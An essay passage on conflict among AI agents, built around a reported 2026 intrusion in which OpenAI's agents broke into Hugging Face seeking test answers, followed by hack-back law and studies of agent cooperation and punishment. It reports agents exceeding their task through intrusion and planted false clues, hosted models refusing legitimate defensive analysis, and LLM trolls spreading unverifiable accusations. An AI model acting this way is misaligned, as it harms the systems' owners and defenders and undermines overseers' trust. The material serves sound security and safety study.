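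Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the intrusion. But the warning didn't lead to a fast response. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to an extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and part of that time fell on a weekend.

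Accounts differ on what went wrong. According to TryHackMe, a site that teaches computer security, the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but didn't raise the alert's severity or call the engineers on duty. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says nothing combined the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

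The company's security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the agents' last recorded action came that afternoon. Hugging Face also repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, advising users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents had reached five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software.

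AI tools probably helped most after the agents were out of the network. Hugging Face had language models work through the full log of the agents' actions, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. noze reports that decoding the agents' traffic turned up four times as many of the secrets they had handled as a simple search of the logs did. This matters for containment because a defender that can't identify every stolen key must replace all its keys or risk letting the attacker back in.

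*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

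None of these accounts mentions a counter-attack or any discussion of one. The closest is the timeline's mention of a "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", during which Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine outside its network. The timeline's summary doesn't explain how the company got the logs or whether the machine's owner agreed. Copying logs does far less harm than wiping a disk, but if the owner didn't give permission, it still crossed the boundary described above.

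### Why attackers are hard to identify

The machine that held those logs belonged to a third party, not to OpenAI or Hugging Face. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had left a service open to the public, and the agents used it as their base. Modal's own systems were not compromised. OpenAI later found that its models had broken into four accounts on four different services.

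If Hugging Face had struck back at the source of the attack, it would have hit Modal's customer and risked destroying the logs it later used to work out what had happened. It would also have achieved little, because the agents worked from many short-lived machines and sent their commands through ordinary public websites. They could have moved elsewhere faster than a defender could disable the machines one by one.

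Identifying an attacker, which security specialists call attribution, involves several separate questions. Hugging Face could see which machine the attack came from and could tell from the pattern of actions that an AI agent was probably responsible. But when it disclosed the intrusion, it didn't know which model was involved, who was running it, or why.

OpenAI didn't know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the intruder. If Hugging Face had accused OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI would have sincerely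 denied it, much as the studio's agent would deny an attack caused by a faulty clean-up rule.

Schneier, a security specialist, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company, though their actions and motives would have been the same. A victim's guess about who is behind an attack can therefore affect escalation as much as the harm does.

Uncertainty also grows with every machine along the route. Suppose an attack passes through three machines, and the defender is 90% sure that it has traced each step correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that it has found the true source is 0.9³, or about 73%, so more than one counter-attack in four would hit the wrong target. This calculation also assumes that the attacker leaves no false clues, but Claude agents left them in Anthropic's test by disguising their programs as one another's.

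An attacker could exploit automatic retaliation by taking over one of the studio's machines and attacking the forecaster from there. The forecaster's agent would attack the studio, the studio's agent would strike back, and the attacker would have started a conflict between the two firms. The attacker couldn't do this if both agents only blocked the traffic and revoked access.

### What American law allows

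The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorisation, according to the legal news site Above the Law. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. A company can do as it likes with an intruder's programs on its own machines, but the act has no exception for a victim who breaks into the attacker's machine, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026). The victim also has no right to enter an innocent party's machine that the attack was routed through.

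The law is less clear about AI agents that act without instructions. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the act when its autonomous agent is the intruder, as happened with OpenAI and, in separate incidents, Anthropic. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI. The owner of a defending agent would face the same uncertainty if the agent broke into an attacker's machine without instructions.

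Companies can already disrupt criminals' networks with a court's help. Since at least 2011, Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But even with a court's involvement, its 2013 action against the Citadel botnet drew criticism for harming innocent third parties.

A White House strategy published in March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, though a strategy can't change a criminal law. On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal groups under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

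The memorandum doesn't change the hacking law either. KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) explains that companies would work under federal contracts, against targets the government selects, and would set aside $1 million that the government could collect if they broke their obligations. The memorandum left open how the government would choose targets and what legal authority would cover disruptive attacks. It gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments two months, until about 12 October, to settle some of these questions.

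Some members of Congress would go further and revive the letters of marque that once let private ships attack enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in 2025 aimed at foreign scam operations (Combs, 2026, *Modern-day privateers*). A newer bill from Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett would let hackers keep a percentage of what they seize (KSL, *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*). In July 2026, a Senate committee also approved a pilot programme for private hacking, which *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) describes as controversial.

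Supporters can point to the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and to the many criminals who live where American courts can't reach them. Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026) gives these figures but opposes the programme. It cites Chris Wysopal, a security executive, who warns that a company could take down a hospital's servers by mistake, and Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, who says the companies would almost certainly break the law in the countries where they act.

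Paying hackers from the assets they seize would add another danger. They would need a steady supply of targets, even though victims want attacks to stop, and would have a reason to be less careful about who counts as a target. Many privateers similarly turned to piracy, especially in peacetime, when they were supposed to return to ordinary trade.

None of these changes would have helped Hugging Face. The memorandum covers foreign criminals chosen by the government, and the Lee–Burchett bill forbids operations against American citizens and companies. OpenAI is American, but nobody knew on 13 July that its agents were responsible. Even under a looser law, someone would have to identify the attacker before deciding whether a counter-attack was legal, and identifying this one took a week.

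### Is defence enough?

If attacking is easier than defending, everyone has a reason to strike first, and a cooperative agent that only defends itself will eventually lose. So some researchers argue that, without a dominant power to police them, agents can coexist stably only if attacking is harder than defending.

A simple inequality shows what that requires. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the attacker's gain if it does, c the cost of trying, q the chance of being caught and penalised, and L the penalty. A self-interested attacker will attack when

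s × G > c + q × L.

Denial works by lowering s, the chance that an attack succeeds, or raising c, the cost of each attempt. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 and each attempt costs 5. With a 20% chance of success, the average gain before costs is 20, so attacking is worthwhile. If better defences cut the chance to 4%, the average gain falls to 4, which is less than the attempt costs, and a self-interested attacker gives up even if nobody punishes it.

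AI agents can upset this balance by lowering the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs 0.5 instead of 5, the defender has to push the chance of success below 0.5% to get the same result. Most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, but the agents could keep trying after thousands of failures. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that machine-speed attacks make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". When attempts cost almost nothing, denial may not be enough without the penalty on the other side of the inequality. But the victim doesn't have to impose that penalty itself, since police, courts or the attacking agent's owner can do so once they know who was responsible.

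Defenders have an old saying that they must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich turned this around in 2009. Once intruders are inside a network, they have to avoid notice at every step, while the defender has to notice only one. If each action has an independent chance d of giving the intruder away, the chance of staying hidden through n actions is

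(1 − d)ⁿ.

If each action has a 0.1% chance of being detected, an intruder has about a 37% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 actions and about a one in 44 million chance through 17,600.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why that number is too optimistic. The chances weren't independent, because the same fault in the alerts could delay the response to every signal. Noticing an intruder also helps only if somebody acts on it. An agent that could isolate a machine without approval might have cut the two and a half days to minutes, but it might also have isolated some machines because of false alarms.

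In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that defenders who obey the law are at a disadvantage against an AI that has escaped human control, because it can use any machine it breaks into, while they need permission to enter that machine even to remove the AI. Hugging Face's trouble with the hosted models looks like more evidence for his view. Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

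But the legal ban on counter-attacks and the models' filters are separate handicaps. The filters slowed Hugging Face's investigation, and the company got around them legally by running a different model. It stressed that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could also reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access. The ban seems to have hindered Hugging Face much less, since the intrusion ended when the company cut off access from its own side.

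A defender that obeys the law and doesn't attack anyone can also publish what it knows, ask for help and share evidence with the other side. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were dealing with the same incident because they were on good enough terms to talk about revoked credentials. That conversation would have been harder if Hugging Face had just wiped a machine it believed was OpenAI's.

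Still, Hugging Face faced a fairly mild opponent. The agents were trying to get test answers, and an engineer who investigated the attack told Forlini that they sent destructive commands to the company's cloud services only as simulations. An agent trying to do damage could have used the same two and a half days to delete everything it reached. The case is good evidence that a company can end an intrusion without striking back, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face would have survived an intrusion meant to do damage.

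A far more capable AI might also prepare in secret, then win with a single attack of a kind that no defender had planned for. Denial could fail against it. Retaliation would be no better, because the victim might be unable to strike back and the attacker might have nothing left within reach. A defender that struck first would be acting on its weakest evidence, before the other side had done anything. A defender can do more by making sure that no single attack is decisive, with backups that its own agents can't delete and separate systems that don't share a password. If the forecaster keeps a second copy of its archive offline, it will still have its data even if the studio's agent deletes the first copy and leaves the cluster.

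## When should a third party handle the conflict?

An offline copy saves the forecaster's archive, but it doesn't stop the studio's agent from moving to another cluster and deleting someone else's archive. The forecaster's agent can't deter it by withdrawing cooperation, because the two will never deal with each other again. Only outsiders, such as the operator of the next cluster and the firms that use it, are left to stop it.

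Outsiders are also useful when the two sides keep dealing with each other. The operator has logs that neither firm wrote, so it can tell a faulty clean-up rule from a deliberate grab for machines. The operator can also end a feud, because it measures both sides' losses on the same scale. If it makes the studio return eight machine-hours and then closes the case, neither agent has to judge whether the other's last retaliation was fair.

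An offender also has more to lose if its other partners respond. Suppose the studio's agent plays the standard prisoner's dilemma with several firms and can gain 2 points by defecting on one of them. If only the victim stops cooperating for good, the threshold for δ is 1/2, as with any grim trigger. If five firms stop, the studio's agent loses 10 points per round instead of 2, and the threshold drops to 1/6. With N firms, it is 1/(N + 1). But a false accusation that all five firms believe does five times as much damage.

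### Reputation

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this kind of response in 1998. In indirect reciprocity, a player helps someone because others will see it and help the player later. Each player has an "image score" that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and players help only those with a high enough score. Helping costs c and gives the other player b. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which players who never help can't take over:

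q × b > c,

where q is the chance of knowing the other player's score. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, players need to know each other's scores more than a third of the time.

A simple score falls after any refusal to help, whether justified or selfish. If the forecaster's agent stops lending to the studio's agent after a cancellation, its own score falls, and other firms may stop lending to it. Players who help everyone, including offenders, keep perfect scores, and if they become common, offenders can thrive again. Later models solve this by making a player's standing also depend on whom it refused, so that refusing an offender doesn't harm it, as in contrite tit for tat. But outsiders need more information to apply such a rule, because they have to check the records of both the player and its partner.

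Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop norms like these. Twelve copies of a model took turns giving away part of their resources, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of three models whose groups grew richer on average over the generations, but two of its five runs failed. Those two started with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs started at 50% or more.

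All three models date from 2024. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents write open-ended gossip about each other instead of keeping scores. The paper notes that Vallinder and Hughes's results depend on favourable starting conditions, and the numbers above support this.

### Mediators and contracts

With a reputation system, each partner still has to decide how to respond to an offender. A mediator responds by a rule that the players know in advance, and they can let it choose their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 3 points. A player who defects without delegating gets 1, because the mediator defects too. The punishment is automatic and lasts one round, so it can't start a feud.

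A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 3 points. A player that defects on a cooperator then keeps 2 of its 5 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 3 points instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 points has this effect.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these mechanisms in four games:

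- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** the game that Morri and colleagues used, with numbers from 2 to 5 instead of 2 to 10.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns or keep them.
- **Public goods game:** three players get 1.5 points each if all contribute and 1 each if none do, but a lone free-rider gets 2.

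The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the best-scoring models.

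| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | n/a |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | n/a |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players. Reputation probably did badly because the models didn't reward a good record, so an agent gained little by behaving well. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

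In theory, information about partners' partners should help. It seemed to make results slightly worse, though the two reputation scores are close enough that the difference may be chance. Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite. When they cut the history from three steps to one, Claude's groups cooperated less and Gemini's stopped improving. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra history may have become clutter, and that agents might do better if they first agreed on how to interpret it. He stresses that CoopEval tested particular versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system could change the ranking.

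Models' scores under contracts also varied widely around the average. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts. Enforcing a contract therefore doesn't protect an agent that agrees to bad terms or is too generous within them.

### Adding hostile agents

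*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a market that included agents set on doing harm, unlike CoopEval's players, which were only selfish. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. A trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. After round 50, the researchers began adding "trolls" that always did this, until trolls made up 16 of the 34 agents.

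The table shows how much an average honest agent earned.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties with bad partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

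The mediator carried out a trade only when both sides would deliver, which denied hostile systems any gain from cheating. It didn't have to work out who was hostile. It was also built into the simulation, free to use and honest, while a company's mediation service might charge a fee or be dishonest.

Contracts did worse here than no mechanism, although they had done best in CoopEval. With contracts, the traders completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. CoopEval's players voted once on a single contract, while these traders had to negotiate one for each deal. The traders also needed less help, because they dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered who had cheated them, which already gave them a reason to behave. On the cluster, a standard contract that every user accepts on joining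 would probably work better than one that the agents negotiate each night.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small differences in the table may be chance. The poor results for the court and for paid punishment are harder to dismiss as chance, because honest agents earned much less under both even in the first 50 rounds, before any troll arrived. Ng and Shen say the court's fees discouraged agents from using it. But an unused court should have left agents about as well off as having no court, so something else must also have lowered their earnings.

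### A planner that rewards and penalises

Instead of waiting for complaints, an outsider can change what agents learn. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a "planning agent" that watches two learners play and adds up to 3 points to each one's score, or takes up to 3 away. Its goal is to maximise V, the players' total score before these adjustments. It changes θₚ, the numbers that define its own policy, in proportion to the sum over players i of

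ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

Here ∇ᵢV measures how a change in player i's policy would affect the total, ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢ measures how the planner's policy affects what player i learns from its adjusted score Vᵢ, and ηᵢ is the size of player i's learning step. A player using LOLA makes a similar calculation for its own benefit, whereas the planner aims to benefit all the players.

The researchers tried it in the prisoner's dilemma and in two milder games. In Chicken, players may defect out of greed but not out of fear, because cooperating is the better response to a defector. In the stag hunt, they may defect out of fear but gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator. The table shows the chance of mutual cooperation after 4,000 games.

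| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 games after the planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, cooperation continued after the planner was removed because neither player gains by defecting once both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to defect returned as soon as the planner was removed. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs.

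A permanent planner needn't reward or penalise players often. At first, when cooperation was rare, the planner mostly rewarded it. Once the players usually cooperated, it switched to penalising defection, which had become rare. The planner did worse when it had to estimate how the players learned instead of knowing it exactly, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 61%.

These players couldn't remember earlier rounds, so after the planner left they couldn't enforce cooperation themselves, the way agents that play tit for tat can. An operator could perhaps fine the firms on its cluster for cancellations until they are used to cooperating, then leave enforcement to them, but Baumann and colleagues didn't test this.

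### When the group does the punishing

If there is no planner or operator, the members of a group can punish offenders themselves. Economists study this with public goods games that allow costly punishment. Punishment often raises contributions in these games, but many of the experiments don't let the punished player retaliate.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that cooperation declined whether players kept the same partners or changed them, and that participants wasted money on confrontations. Punishment by a group can therefore start the same kind of feud as retaliation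 between two agents.

Anonymity would protect punishers from revenge, but it doesn't ensure that they punish the right people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world, and some groups punished high contributors as much as low ones. In some places, this cancelled the benefit of having punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens were among those who often punished generous players, while students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to profit from cooperating. According to *Human nature the world over not so fast*, the most cooperative participants contributed 90% of their tokens on average and the least cooperative 29%.

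Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. They conclude that the power to punish helps only where people already share strong norms of cooperation. A newly formed group of agents from different companies may not share such norms.

Language models have made similar mistakes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated the public goods experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open model. Each player could put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot, then anonymously pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments but lowered them by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens with the models. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted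 players who contributed less.

Vallinder and Hughes also let their agents give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters, and its groups ended up much poorer than without this option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups ended up richer, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in some 7,200. Either the threat of punishment was enough to make these groups richer, or the difference between runs was luck.

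Somebody has to carry out even well-aimed punishment, and each member would prefer that another do it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave language models a choice each round between a group that could punish and one that couldn't. Ng and Shen report that ordinary models in this study contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. The penalty also has to be large enough. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round of selection when the researchers let the model set the penalties, but higher fixed penalties led the group to cooperate.

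A single enforcer avoids some of these problems. The cluster's operator doesn't have to fear that the studio will cancel its jobs in revenge, and its fees can cover the cost of enforcement. But the firms then depend on what the operator believes and whom it favours.

### False reports and biased judges

Ng and Shen also tested how well hostile agents could lie. In the market that had a mediator, they replaced the simple trolls with ones run by DeepSeek-V3 and rewrote their instructions six times to make them more harmful. Crude accusations did little, because honest agents could check them against a public record of trades. The most effective trolls mentioned a real trade and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 offers meant to waste the honest agents' time.

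In the 50 rounds after the trolls arrived, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than in the same period with simple trolls, and their earnings over the whole run were 13% lower. The market kept working because honest agents that agreed to trade could still use the mediator. However, the first and crudest set of instructions appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, and if that gain was due to chance, the 13% loss could be too.

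Whoever judges a dispute should therefore give weight to claims about what happened, which logs can confirm, and little weight to one agent's account of another's motives. Penalties for false reports help, but they also discourage true ones. In Ng and Shen's court, an agent lost 1 point for filing a complaint and another 2 if the complaint failed, while a successful complaint earned the victim 3. Overall, a victim gained 2 points if it won and lost 3 if it didn't, so it should complain only if its chance of winning was above 60%. The studio could exploit such a rule by making its cancellations hard to prove.

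Judges may also collude with one of the parties. Suppose five agents vote on who started a fight, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 6% of the time. But if two of the five always side with the offender, the majority is right only when the other three are all right, so it is wrong 49% of the time, and if three side with the offender, it is always wrong.

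### Calling in a person

Developers now give their models written guidance on dealing with other agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to treat the agents it works with much like colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, while staying on guard and updating its view of them based on how they act. Claude may be suspicious of an outside agent that proves adversarial. If the agents around it drift towards something harmful, Claude should refuse to join in and tell a person where it can. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to treat instructions in tool outputs or quoted text as information that carries no authority. They also tell a model acting on its own to stay within the scope its user agreed to and take care over side effects that are hard to reverse.

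On the cluster, both documents point towards caution, refusing to help with harm, and asking a person. The constitution also covers false reports of approval. If the studio's agent, which has no authority to approve a cancellation, says that the operator has approved one, Claude should treat this only as a report and check it before doing anything serious. Because these principles are general, they leave a good deal to the model's judgment, such as how much loss to accept before it stops lending or how soon to trust a repentant agent again.

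Asking a person takes time. Suppose the forecaster's agent is 80% sure that the studio attacked on purpose, and its planned response would deprive the studio of 100 machine-hours. If it acts at once, there is a one-in-five chance that it harms an innocent party, so the expected harm is 20 machine-hours. If the forecaster loses one machine-hour for every hour of waiting, and the agent counts both firms' losses equally, the agent should be willing to wait up to 20 hours for an answer that would settle the matter. If the forecaster loses 100 machine-hours every hour, the agent should wait at most 12 minutes. If a lock stops the losses, the agent can wait much longer.

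People can also fall behind. At one minute each, a person would need 293 hours to review the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion. If agents refer ten ordinary disputes an hour and the operator can settle six, 32 will be waiting after an eight-hour shift, and the operator will need more than five more hours to reach the last one. An attacker could create such a queue by filing false reports, so the operator should limit how many open cases each agent can have and handle cases of continuing harm first.

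The constitution suggests that during long tasks Claude look for ways to lose less time to waiting, such as putting a question to a person and continuing with work that it can undo. It also says Claude should be especially careful before doing anything destructive. The forecaster's agent could follow this by locking its jobs, saving the logs, ceasing to lend machines to the studio and sending the operator a short report. It also needs instructions in case nobody replies. Its owner could have it keep the lock in place but offer the studio one machine again after a day, so that the lending doesn't end permanently because a message went unanswered.
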